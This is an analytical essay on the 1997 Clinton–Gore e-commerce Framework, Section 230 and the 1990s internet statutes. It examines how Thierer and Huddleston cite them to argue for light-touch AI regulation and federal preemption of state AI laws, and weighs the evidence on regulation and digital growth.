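# The Clinton–Gore Light-Touch Internet Framework as a Precedent for AI Policy

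## What the 1997 Framework and the laws around it said

*A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* is a policy paper that the Clinton White House released on 1 July 1997. The administration wanted governments, including its own, to let companies lead the development of business on the internet and to write few new rules, all of them simple. People now usually cite the Framework as an example of light-touch regulation, which means making few, narrow rules, mostly after someone has shown a harm. Light-touch regulation also favors self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules. The American policy analysts Adam Thierer and Jennifer Huddleston later used the Framework as a model for regulating AI, together with Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The documents leave more for government to do than the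 phrase "light touch" suggests.

### Who wrote it and why

Ira Magaziner, a former business-strategy consultant, ran the project as Clinton's senior adviser for policy development. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks Announcing the Electronic Commerce Initiative*, credited him with bringing the agencies together. Magaziner (2000) said in *Keynote Address, October 23, 1999* that the work grew out of a 1994 request to find ways to keep the economic expansion going. The internet was not on his group's original list, and he said the people around the table laughed when he forecast that it would drive the world economy for decades.

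About eighteen agencies took part. The working group met for eighteen months and consulted businesses, academics and consumer groups, according to the White House's *About a Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It also put a draft on the web for comment, which was unusual then. That draft, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1996), is labelled number nine and dated 11 December, and it already has the nine issue areas of the final paper. Magaziner counted eighteen drafts in all and said that public comments led to perhaps a hundred good changes.

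Online commerce was tiny. The Framework put 1995 sales at $200 million in a footnote, and said they could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. Reagle (1997) reprinted the footnote for the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops common standards for the web, in *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"*.

Magaziner said two worries led to the paper. The first was that companies could not predict how different countries would treat an electronic contract or signature. The second was that governments might stifle the internet. The European Union was considering a "bit tax" on every transmission, American states were looking at taxes on online sales, and Congress had begun to legislate against indecent content. Magaziner also admitted that his group did not know where the technology was heading. He took this as a reason to try private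 rules first, because government can still pass a law if they fail, whereas a flawed law is hard to correct. The argument is good as long as the harm done in the meantime can be repaired.

### The five principles

Clinton and Gore (1997), in *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, addressed five principles to governments everywhere, not only to Washington:

1. *The private sector should lead.* Governments should encourage self-regulation "wherever appropriate". Where official action or a treaty is necessary, companies should have a formal part in making it.
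2. *Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.* They should refrain from "new and unnecessary" regulations, procedures, taxes and tariffs. Rules written for one technology are likely to be out of date by the time they pass.
3. *Where government must be involved, it should aim for a predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment.* Its proper tasks include ensuring competition, protecting intellectual property and privacy, preventing fraud and helping to settle disputes.
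4. *Governments should recognize the unique qualities of the Internet.* They should not assume that sixty years of telephone and broadcasting rules fit it, and they should revise or drop old laws that get in the way. New regulation needs an important goal with broad consensus behind it.
5. *Governments should facilitate electronic commerce on a global basis.* The legal outcome of a sale should not depend on where the buyer or seller lives.

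Magaziner defended this policy on the grounds that he expected fierce competition and almost unlimited bandwidth on the internet. Governments had regulated telephone companies because they were licensed monopolies, and broadcasters because spectrum was scarce, and he thought neither reason applied to the internet. In the same lecture he favoured a very active government role in health care, so he was not against regulation in general.

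The White House also issued the principles in two shorter versions, which differ from the full text in important ways. The executive summary, the White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, lists government's tasks under the third principle and then adds "not to regulate", which is not in the full text. The addition is odd, since protecting privacy or competition usually requires regulation. The summary also omits the remark that government agreements may prove necessary to protect consumers, and the fourth principle's test for when regulation is acceptable. Clinton's directive to federal agencies, the White House's *Electronic Commerce* (1997), is slightly less hands-off than the full text. It keeps the remark on consumers, does not include "not to regulate", and omits the word "minimalist". Anyone who quotes only the executive summary will therefore describe a more hands-off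 policy than the one the administration adopted.

The words "light touch" do not appear in any of these versions of the principles or in the running text of the Framework, which uses "non-regulatory", "market-oriented" and "minimalist". The phrase appears in the *Joint Statement From Australia and the United States on Electronic Commerce* of 30 November 1998. The two governments agreed to avoid unnecessary regulation and, where regulation is necessary, to rely on a "light touch" environment. The phrase therefore described regulation that governments do adopt. In the same passage, the two governments accepted that self-regulation may sometimes need legislation to make it effective.

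### The nine issues, and where government kept a hand in

Most of the Framework applies the principles to nine issues, which the authors grouped as financial, legal and market-access questions.

| Issue | What the administration wanted | What it left for governments to do |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and taxation | No tariffs on products delivered online; no new taxes on internet commerce | Negotiate at the World Trade Organization (WTO); get American states to agree on one simple approach |
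| Electronic payments | No rigid rules while the technology was young | Watch experiments case by case; perhaps act later on soundness, consumer protection and crime |
| Commercial code | Freedom for parties to set their own terms | Pass uniform laws that make electronic contracts enforceable |
| Intellectual property | Clear and effective copyright, patent and trademark protection | Ratify treaties and write the laws to carry them out |
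| Privacy | Industry codes built on notice and choice | Step in if the codes fail |
| Security | A voluntary, market-driven system of encryption keys | Promote key recovery; control exports |
| Telecommunications and information technology | Competition and open access to networks | Regulate through an independent body; remove trade barriers |
| Content | Ratings and filters in place of broadcast-style rules | Prosecute fraud; discuss content laws with trading partners |
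| Technical standards | Standards set by the market | Oppose government mandates abroad |

On standards and content the third column holds little. On several other issues the administration had a good deal of law in mind.

Copyright is the clearest case. In December 1996, governments concluded two treaties at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, to extend copyright to digital networks. The White House said an effective legal framework was necessary to deter the theft of intellectual property, and it was already drafting legislation to implement the treaties rather than proposing to leave piracy to an industry code.

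The Framework says the market should set technical standards, but its encryption policy included a technical requirement from government, called key recovery. In this design, someone keeps a means of unlocking encrypted data, for use if the owner loses the key or if the police obtain lawful authority to read the data. The administration called its key system voluntary and market-driven, yet it sought a statute on the release of keys to law enforcement and kept export controls on encryption products, though it had loosened them. The law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding (1997), in *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet*, told its clients that the government encouraged key recovery at home and required it for exports of high-security products. Software companies objected that they needed strong encryption to make commerce safe.

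The White House wanted freedom for websites, but also rules for the telephone companies that carried their traffic. It restated principles that Gore had given to a telecommunications conference in Buenos Aires in 1994, including interconnection at fair prices, antitrust safeguards, open access to networks without discrimination, and an independent regulator. Its stated goal was for online services to reach customers "on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms".

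The administration relied on self-regulation to protect privacy. Magaziner expected websites to join private programmes such as TRUSTe or that of the Better Business Bureau. A member site would tell visitors what data it collected and why, let them opt out of uses they disliked, submit to audits, and in return display a seal. Consumers who cared about privacy would favour sites with the seal, which would give other sites a reason to join. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, could pursue a site that displayed the seal fraudulently. Magaziner thought a comprehensive privacy statute would be unenforceable because some 20,000 new websites appeared every week and servers could move to the Seychelles.

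The White House warned that it would face growing pressure to take "a more direct role" if industry did not address privacy concerns, and that it would "reevaluate this policy" if private efforts could not provide effective protection. It was blunter about data on children, saying that the problem needed prompt attention and that "otherwise, government action may be required." At the launch, Clinton said that a hands-off approach to commerce must not mean indifference to protecting children.

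### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 as part of the Telecommunications Act, a much larger statute that also set competition rules for telephone markets. It became law on 8 February 1996, almost seventeen months before the Framework. It was prompted by two court rulings that depended on an old distinction in libel law between publishers and distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a libel it repeats as if it had written the words itself, while a distributor, such as a newsstand or a library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel.

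In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial court treated an early online service as a distributor. CompuServe carried a publication called Rumorville, which an outside firm uploaded without CompuServe seeing it first. The court held that CompuServe was not liable for libelous statements in Rumorville unless it knew or had reason to know of them.

Four years later, a New York state court reached the opposite result for Prodigy, a competitor with at least two million subscribers. An unknown user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, used software to screen posts for offensive language, and had "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995) ruled that these choices made Prodigy a publisher, even though users posted 60,000 messages a day. The judge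 dismissed the fear that services would stop moderating as a result, reasoning that if customers wanted a family-oriented service, the market would pay for the extra legal risk.

Chris Cox, a Republican congressman who read about the ruling in the *Wall Street Journal*, did not share that confidence. Cox (2020), in *The PACT Act and Section 230*, later told the Senate that a service became liable for everything if it tried to keep order but was safe if it removed nothing. In June 1995, he and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill as an alternative to the Communications Decency Act, a Senate measure against indecent material online, but House and Senate negotiators put both into the final law. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in June 1997, days before the Framework came out. The Justice Department had defended them, so the Framework's preference for filters and ratings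 was a significant change of course, as Wiley, Rein & Fielding noted.

The section stands in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, and it gives two protections:

- A provider or user of an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.
- A provider or user is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", or for giving others the tools to filter such material.

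The first protection covers only content that someone else made. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content has no protection for it, so a newspaper's website is protected for a reader's letter but not for its own articles. Courts therefore ask whether the defendant provides or uses an online service, whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher, and whether the information came from somebody else. The protection applies only if all three answers are yes.

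Much of the law's breadth comes from how judges have read it. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) traces this reading to *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 federal appeals ruling. A hoaxer had posted advertisements that gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number and offered T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran complained to America Online, and when similar advertisements kept appearing, he argued that it was liable as a distributor with notice. The court rejected this argument, and other appeals courts largely followed, though some recent decisions have begun to read the law more narrowly. On the *Zeran* reading, the statute undid the Prodigy ruling and also removed the notice-based liability that CompuServe had still faced.

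Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims or claims under communications-privacy statutes, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain sex-trafficking claims. States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but it preempts state laws that conflict with it, meaning that federal law displaces them and nobody may sue under them.

Congress also declared a policy of keeping the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". That statement is broader than the rules that follow it. The House had passed a clause under which the act gave the Federal Communications Commission no authority to regulate the internet, but the negotiators removed that clause.

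### From policy paper to law

The Framework had no legal force outside the executive branch and could not bind Congress, the courts or the states. Clinton's directive of the same day told agency heads to follow the Framework's five principles, set thirteen tasks, many with twelve-month deadlines, and required progress reports to him and Gore every six months.

Parts of the programme did not require a US statute. In May 1998 WTO members declared that they would not impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a new private non-profit body, took over management of internet domain names under an agreement with the Commerce Department. The plans for electronic contracts did require a statute. In October 1999 Magaziner spoke as if Congress had already passed one, but the measure he cited was still a Senate bill. Clinton signed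 it in June 2000.

Congress passed three further statutes in October 1998. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Cox and Wyden also sponsored, barred states and localities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access and from taxing electronic commerce in multiple or discriminatory ways. It preempted state law but did not exempt online purchases from ordinary sales tax. Congress later made the ban permanent.

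The Digital Millennium Copyright Act carried out the WIPO treaties. It bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works and selling tools for doing so, with criminal penalties for some violations. Because Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, the Act also addressed when a service must pay for its users' copyright infringement. A hosting service avoids damages if it meets certain conditions, chiefly promptly removing infringing material after a copyright owner gives notice. Congress thus kept for copyright the kind of duty to act on notice that the court in *Zeran* had refused to impose for libel.

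Within sixteen months of the Framework, Congress acted on its warning about children's data by passing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Commercial websites that are aimed at children under 13, or that knowingly collect data from them, must post a privacy notice and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. The FTC writes and enforces the detailed rules. It may also approve an industry's own code, and a company that follows an approved code is treated as complying with the rules.

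## How Thierer and Huddleston argue from the internet to AI

Adam Thierer and Jennifer Huddleston work at American think tanks that favor free markets. Thierer spent years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and is now at the R Street Institute. Huddleston is at the Cato Institute. Both think the United States should treat AI as it treated the internet in the 1990s. They make the case across studies, blog posts and testimony rather than in one formal argument, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

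1. In the 1990s, American policy left people free by default to build and sell things on the internet.
2. That freedom is why American companies came to lead the world's digital industries.
3. Europe regulated as a precaution, and its digital industries fell behind.
4. AI, like the internet, is a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every industry and a future that nobody can predict.
5. The United States should therefore give AI the same freedom by default.

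The comparison with Europe supports the claim about cause. American companies might have led for reasons unrelated to the Framework, but if a similarly rich region chose the opposite policy and did badly, policy becomes a more likely explanation. The conclusion also depends on a judgment that is not on the list, that the internet's benefits justified the harm it did and that AI's will too.

Thierer and Huddleston differ in how much they credit policy for American success in the digital revolution. In *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution*, which the R Street Institute published in August 2024, Thierer wrote that Americans had dominated the digital revolution "thanks to these policy choices". Huddleston called the light-touch approach "critical" to American success in a November 2023 post for the Cato Institute, but in *Is There a Federal AI Framework* (2026) described it as "part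 of what created" the conditions for that success. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it gives less support for applying the same approach to AI, because if policy was one cause among several, copying it may not reproduce the result.

### Two defaults

Thierer (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*. He says governments must choose between two defaults. Under permissionless innovation, people may build and sell a new technology unless someone shows that it does serious harm. Under the precautionary principle, they must first show that it is acceptably safe. The choice determines who has to produce evidence, and because evidence about a new technology is usually thin, it will often decide the outcome as well.

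Thierer compares permissionless innovation to the presumption of innocence in court. The comparison gives only limited support to his position. Courts presume innocence to protect people from wrongful punishment, and they accept that some guilty people will go free. When a government wrongly allows an unsafe product, people other than its maker are harmed, which is why drug makers must show that new drugs are safe before selling them.

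Thierer also distinguishes technologies "born free" from those "born in regulatory captivity". A technology is born in captivity if an agency already has rules for its industry when it arrives, as happened to cable television, satellites and wireless. For example, he blames federal licensing policy for the failure of DuMont, which tried to become a national television network in the 1950s, and says viewers then waited 30 years for a fourth network, Fox. Personal computers were born free, since Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no license to sell their products, though general consumer-protection law and the common law applied to them.

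On this account, the computer industry was already free in the 1970s, two decades before the Framework. Thierer credits the politicians of the 1990s with keeping the internet out of the old system by opening it to commercial use, passing a Telecommunications Act that barely mentioned it apart from Section 230, and publishing the Framework. He calls Section 230, a liability statute, the "lynchpin" of the growth of online platforms and thinks it probably did more for the economy than any other provision Congress has passed in fifty years.

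AI falls partly into both categories. Nobody needs a license to release a chatbot, but software that diagnoses patients or approves loans enters industries that already have regulators. Thierer and Huddleston therefore want to remove some existing rules as well as avoid new ones. Huddleston, for example, suggests "sandboxes" in health care and finance, where companies could test AI products that current rules prevent.

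Thierer and Huddleston also rely on the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Huddleston's example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which kept some AI products off the European market early on. She compares predicting AI's path in 2026 to predicting the internet's in 1996. The pacing problem is a good reason to avoid detailed rules tied to one technology, but a weaker reason to wait, because slow lawmaking also gives harms more time to spread. Lawmakers could also address the problem with rules that expire or broad duties that do not name a technology.

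### How Thierer's case developed

Thierer's early praise for the Framework concerned internet policy, not AI. In *Let's Craft the Perfect Internet Policy… No, Wait, It's Already Been Done!* (2012), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he reprinted the five principles and said he continued to "genuflect" before the document. He wanted liberals and conservatives to drop their pet regulatory causes and unite behind it. At Mercatus he developed his support for the Framework into a general position on new technology. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (second edition, 2016) argued for what its subtitle called "comprehensive technological freedom".

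Thierer applied the position to AI at length in his March 2023 study for R Street. He called the Biden administration's recent "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" fear-based, though he acknowledged that it was not yet a formal regulatory agenda. He said the Framework's five principles could guide AI policy instead. He favored governing AI through private standards, negotiation among interested groups, product recalls, consumer-protection law and lawsuits rather than prior approval.

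His August 2024 essay marked the 25th anniversary of a speech by Magaziner and ended with four recommendations:

1. Make the freedom to code, compute and innovate the national default, so that anyone who opposes a new technology has to show why it should not go ahead.
2. Block new AI agencies and licensing schemes.
3. Review old rules and reform or repeal those that hold back computing.
4. Set a national policy, with Congress preempting costly and conflicting state and local rules as needed.

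Thierer presented these four recommendations as the same principles "that powered the digital revolution", but they match the Framework only loosely. The Framework listed jobs for government, such as protecting privacy and ensuring competition, and none of the recommendations corresponds to that list. The preemption recommendation draws more on the statutes of the 1990s than on the Framework, which called for the states to agree among themselves on a simple approach to taxing internet commerce.

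In 2024 Thierer also proposed a "learning period moratorium", a temporary federal bar on many new AI-specific rules. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a House committee that Congress would ideally preempt state AI rules outright, but might be unable to agree on a national policy. He argued that a moratorium would give small companies room to grow and officials time to learn which problems needed rules. At this stage he wanted it to cover new federal rules as well as state and local ones.

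In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, his May 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer said American developers were under pressure from both European regulation (a "Brussels Effect") and state regulation (a "Sacramento Effect"). Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. The argument had begun as advice to all governments, but in practice it had become mainly a case for stopping American states from legislating.

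The number of bills overstates the burden on companies, because most bills fail and many restrict little. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen funded research.

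### Huddleston's four principles

Huddleston made four recommendations of her own in the November 2023 post. Policymakers should first ask which harms existing law already covers, and should consider removing rules as well as adding them. Congress should prevent a patchwork of state laws. Schools and public campaigns should teach people about AI and the media, because society learned to cope with doctored photographs and video without banning them. Governments should limit their own use of AI where it threatens civil liberties, such as in policing, while adopting it where it improves services. She reaffirmed all four in June 2026.

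Huddleston's model for preemption comes from home-sharing. Some states stopped their cities from banning services such as Airbnb but let them keep their rules on noise and trash. She would similarly stop states from broadly regulating or banning AI but let them decide how their own agencies use it.

Thierer and Huddleston agree on a light-touch default and on preemption but differ in emphasis. Thierer writes about innovation culture and the race with China, and treats the Framework as a founding text. In her 2023 post, Huddleston appeals to the presumption of freedom in the 1990s without naming the Framework, and gives more space to how government itself might use AI. She also pays more attention to how Congress should delegate power to agencies, while Thierer mostly wants to block new agencies.

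In September 2025 Huddleston, in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, warned against giving any agency authority over a whole category such as data or AI. She accepted narrower grants of power, such as COPPA, the children's privacy law, which gives the FTC specific powers to deal with a particular harm. COPPA's parental-consent rule applies to websites whether or not anyone has shown that they do harm, so she concedes that some precaution is acceptable where the danger is specific and Congress has defined it.

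### A hiring law under each default

In 2024 Colorado passed a law covering AI used in hiring, housing, health care and education. As Fu and Phillips-Robins describe it, the law would require developers to document their systems, assess them for racial, gender and political bias, and take "reasonable" care to protect people from discrimination. In 2025 legislators delayed its start to June 2026.

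Under a law like this, before any employer uses software for ranking job applicants, the company that makes it has to look for bias, keep records and be ready to defend the care it took. This is a fairly mild form of precaution. Thierer describes such laws as part of a "permitting process", but the duties that Fu and Phillips-Robins list do not include a permit.

Under permissionless innovation, the company can sell the tool at once. If the tool learned from an employer's past decisions and ranks women lower, a rejected applicant or a government agency has to discover this, gather evidence and bring a case under ordinary discrimination law. The tool may keep ranking people in the meantime. The defendant will usually be the employer because, as Fu and Phillips-Robins point out, the software supplier is harder to sue. But makers of tools that do not discriminate avoid the paperwork, which matters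 most to a small company without lawyers.

Huddleston says the problem in such cases is usually a bad actor rather than the technology. That explanation fits fraud well but fits this hiring example badly, because neither the software's maker nor the employer meant to discriminate. Existing law can cover some unintended discrimination, but to use it, an applicant first has to learn that software ranked her and have some idea why.

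The moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would have blocked most of a Colorado-style law while leaving general discrimination law in force. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) advised states to write technology-neutral rules. It suggested that a state could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making in lending instead of passing a law on AI bias in lending. That may not have worked, because the House text also protected "automated decision systems", a category that included statistical modeling and data analytics. To be safe, a state would have needed a rule that applied equally to comparable systems outside that category.

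### From a tax ban to a ban on AI laws

Thierer's main precedent for the moratorium is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The late-2025 Cato Institute post on preemption cites the same act and Section 230.

| | Internet Tax Freedom Act | House AI moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Impose new taxes on internet access, or multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce | Enforce laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems |
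| What states could still do | Charge ordinary sales tax | Enforce general laws that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way, and laws that made AI easier to deploy |
| First term | Three years | Ten years |

In 1998 Congress allowed states to tax online business but not to single it out, and the House wanted to set much the same limit on state regulation of AI. But equal treatment is far easier to define for a tax than for a safety rule. A state can tax a book at the same rate whoever sells it, but when only AI creates a risk, an equal rule is hard to write because there is nothing comparable to regulate.

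The tax act also cost the states only revenue, whereas a bar on substantive regulation would remove protections and leave people with whatever general law covered them. The argument for the act's benefits does not apply to such a bar either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025) that taxes would have raised the price of broadband and reduced the number of subscribers. Rules on testing or liability might also raise prices, but unlike a tax on access, they could make a product safer or more trusted.

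Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, opposed the House text in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025), arguing that its definitions were so broad that they might cover a city's data-based system for deciding which buildings to inspect first. She accepted that internet sales in 1998 were plausibly interstate commerce, but did not think the same was true of Tennessee regulating a Tennessee company's AI products for Tennessee schools. She also noted that Thierer's original proposal was more modest and would have let states require transparency. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, also contrasted the tax act's clear target with the moratorium's breadth.

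Another objection is that Congress seldom preempts state law without putting a federal rule in its place. Frazier and Thierer replied that Congress had preempted state law this way in the 1990s, and cited the Telecommunications Act and the tax act. The Telecommunications Act is a poor example, since it came with federal competition rules for telephone markets. The tax act is a better example, and Section 230 may be the best, because it displaced state law on liability, which is closer to regulation than a tax is. But Section 230 did so for only one kind of claim, while the House proposal covered almost every state law aimed at AI.

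A learning period might not stay temporary. Congress renewed the tax ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, a history that the National Taxpayers Union's *Internet Tax Freedom Still Matters Today* recounts with approval. Supporters of the AI moratorium can take this as proof that the ban worked, but a state legislator could reasonably take it as a warning that the moratorium would become permanent too.

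The House passed the ten-year moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate version would have withheld $42 billion in broadband funds unless states agreed not to enforce AI laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release about the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. Seventeen Republican governors and forty state attorneys general objected. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, over cutting the term to five years, but the talks failed.

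On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, and Trump signed the bill without it three days later. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Blackburn said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. By early December that effort was faltering too, Reason (2025) reported, after the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill was not the best place for it.

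### Whether the advocates read the Framework selectively

The Clinton administration was much less hands-off on copyright and encryption than the five principles Thierer admires. Goldsmith (2018) observed in *The Failure of Internet Freedom* that it made exceptions to its policy of non-regulation "most notably, and self-servingly, to protect intellectual property". He presumably meant that it wanted strict rules only where they helped American companies.

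Thierer responded to this sort of complaint in 2012, writing that some people would "nitpick" about encryption and copyright, but that it would be hard to come up with a better set of general principles. This is a fair enough defense of the principles, since one can admire a policy and regret its exceptions. But he now also uses the Framework as evidence that light-touch policy made American companies successful, and the exceptions matter to that claim. Those companies grew up under the whole set of policies, including new copyright law and COPPA, so their success cannot show that the five principles would have worked alone.

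Thierer's quotations also make the policy look more hands-off than it was. The 2012 post reprints the principles from the executive summary, which adds the phrase "not to regulate". The 2023 study quotes the call for a "minimalist" legal environment but omits the list of government tasks that follows.

Magaziner had argued that central control of the internet was impossible even if it were desirable, and Thierer quoted this with approval in 2012. But Goldsmith's 2018 essay described how China blocked foreign sites, monitored internet users and punished those who broke its speech rules. Thierer conceded in 2024 that Magaziner had been "a bit overzealous" in calling censorship effectively impossible, but he did not think this weakened the case for the policy. Magaziner's mistake does weaken that case somewhat, because he had given the impossibility of control as one reason for not attempting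 it.

Yochai Benkler, then a law professor at New York University, complained instead that the Framework was too narrow. In *Net Regulation* (2000), he imagined a fifteenth-century government responding to the printing press with a "Framework for Print-Based Commerce". This document would spend a few sentences on religion, science and politics, then turn to magazine advertisements, order forms and copyright in popular novels. The parody is a little unfair, because the real Framework also dealt with privacy and content. But its subject was buying and selling, and it offers little to a government deciding how courts or police should use AI.

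Benkler also searched for every bill in Congress that mentioned the internet or related terms between 1989 and 1999. He found 761, of which 62 became laws or resolutions, including 29 in the Congress that sat when the Framework came out. Many served purposes other than restricting business, such as putting government documents online or paying for school connections, and one would have made boxing associations publish their ratings on the web. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington left the internet alone, because Congress was funding it, promoting it and, in some areas, regulating it.

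## Whether light regulation caused American digital success, and at what cost

Advocates of light-touch regulation often cite the size of the American digital economy. In 2022 it produced over $4 trillion in gross output and $2.6 trillion in value added, or 10 percent of GDP. They add that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American.

Gross output makes the sector look larger than it is because it counts some sales twice. If a hosting company sells $40 of server time to a developer, who then sells $100 of apps, gross output is $140. Value added subtracts what each business buys from others, so it is $100. GDP also measures value added, so the right figure to compare with it is the sector's $2.6 trillion in value added. Dividing the $4 trillion in gross output by a GDP of about $26 trillion would put the digital share above 15 percent instead of at 10 percent.

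Neither figure shows what caused the growth. The United States was rich and led the world in computing well before 1997. China has also produced digital giants, such as Tencent and Alibaba, under a government that censors and closely controls the internet, so a country can build a large digital industry without light regulation. Better evidence has to come from places or periods where the law differed but other conditions were similar.

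### Evidence that the law mattered

Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, argued that Silicon Valley outdid the rest of the world because American legislators and judges reduced the liability of online services for what their users did and left privacy mostly unregulated, while Europe, Japan and South Korea were stricter. In his view, the usual explanations, universities and venture capital, explain only why the region outdid other parts of the United States.

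Chander gives the hypothetical example of investors in 2005 considering a start-up whose users share videos. They might lose everything if one copyright suit could close the site, and American law made that loss less likely. He also reports that Google and Yahoo kept their search servers out of Japan because they feared that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal.

Chander, whose research Google helped to fund, relies on statutes, cases and anecdotes. This evidence makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure its effect. Federal law alone cannot have been enough, since it applied equally to Boston and Silicon Valley.

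Chander's account also differs from Thierer's in describing a "cobbled industrial policy" in which all three branches of government deliberately favored internet companies. He compares this to how nineteenth-century American judges, on one well-known account, changed liability rules to help industry at the expense of the poor. If he is right, the government not only stayed out of the way but also relieved companies of costs that other people then had to bear.

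*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) estimates the effect of one legal change. In 2006 the American cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept each customer's programs on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued, and in August 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the system did not infringe their copyrights. Investors took the ruling as good news for cloud computing in general. French and German courts allowed such companies to do less.

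Lerner and Rafert compared venture investment in American and European cloud companies before and after the rulings, which removes trends common to both regions. They estimated that the rulings brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to about $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years. Investment in French and German cloud companies fell relative to the rest of the EU.

This is the best-designed of the studies, though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that praised the internet tax ban, commissioned Lerner's original version. The financial crisis also deepened a month after the Cablevision ruling. If it hurt European venture capital more than American, the study would overstate the ruling's effect, though the comparison within Europe reduces this concern. Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they cannot tell whether society gained overall,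 because film studios and other established companies may have invested less.

The Cablevision ruling helped technology companies by narrowing copyright, whereas the Framework called for strong copyright. Chander similarly credits limits on copyright, and says that the Clinton administration initially favored copyright owners before Congress protected hosting services. This evidence supports low liability for online services but offers little reason to credit the Framework.

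The numbers for Section 230 are weaker. *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* (Inserra 2026), a Cato Institute paper, reports that getting a lawsuit dismissed early usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while a full case can cost hundreds of thousands, a difference that matters a great deal to a small company. It also cites a 2019 study by Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, in which 28 percent of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8 percent of digital music start-ups, which faced stricter copyright liability. However, music services also have to license songs from a few powerful record companies, which would make success harder under any liability rule.

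### What Europe's privacy law did to apps

The most striking estimate of harm from strict regulation concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the rate at which new apps arrived fell by 47.2 percent. Later writers sometimes confuse these two results. Marar (2026), for example, wrote in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* that 33 percent fewer new apps entered the market.

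The apps that disappeared had few users, with about 3 percent of the market between them. The fall in new apps probably mattered more, since the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. They did not put a value on any gain in privacy, although new apps became somewhat less likely to request sensitive data.

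The study of the GDPR by Janßen and colleagues has no real control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the GDPR affected the whole world. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a critique of the study, argues that it left out a key variable and probably overestimated how many apps the law drove out. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time.

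Google's purge could explain many of the disappearances, but it does not explain why new apps also fell by half in Apple's store. The fall began before May 2018 in both stores. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app boom may have been ending anyway.

Even if the estimates are right, they do little to explain why America leads Europe. A law that reduced the number of apps worldwide would have hurt American developers too, and by 2018 American companies had been ahead for years.

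### Other explanations for the American lead

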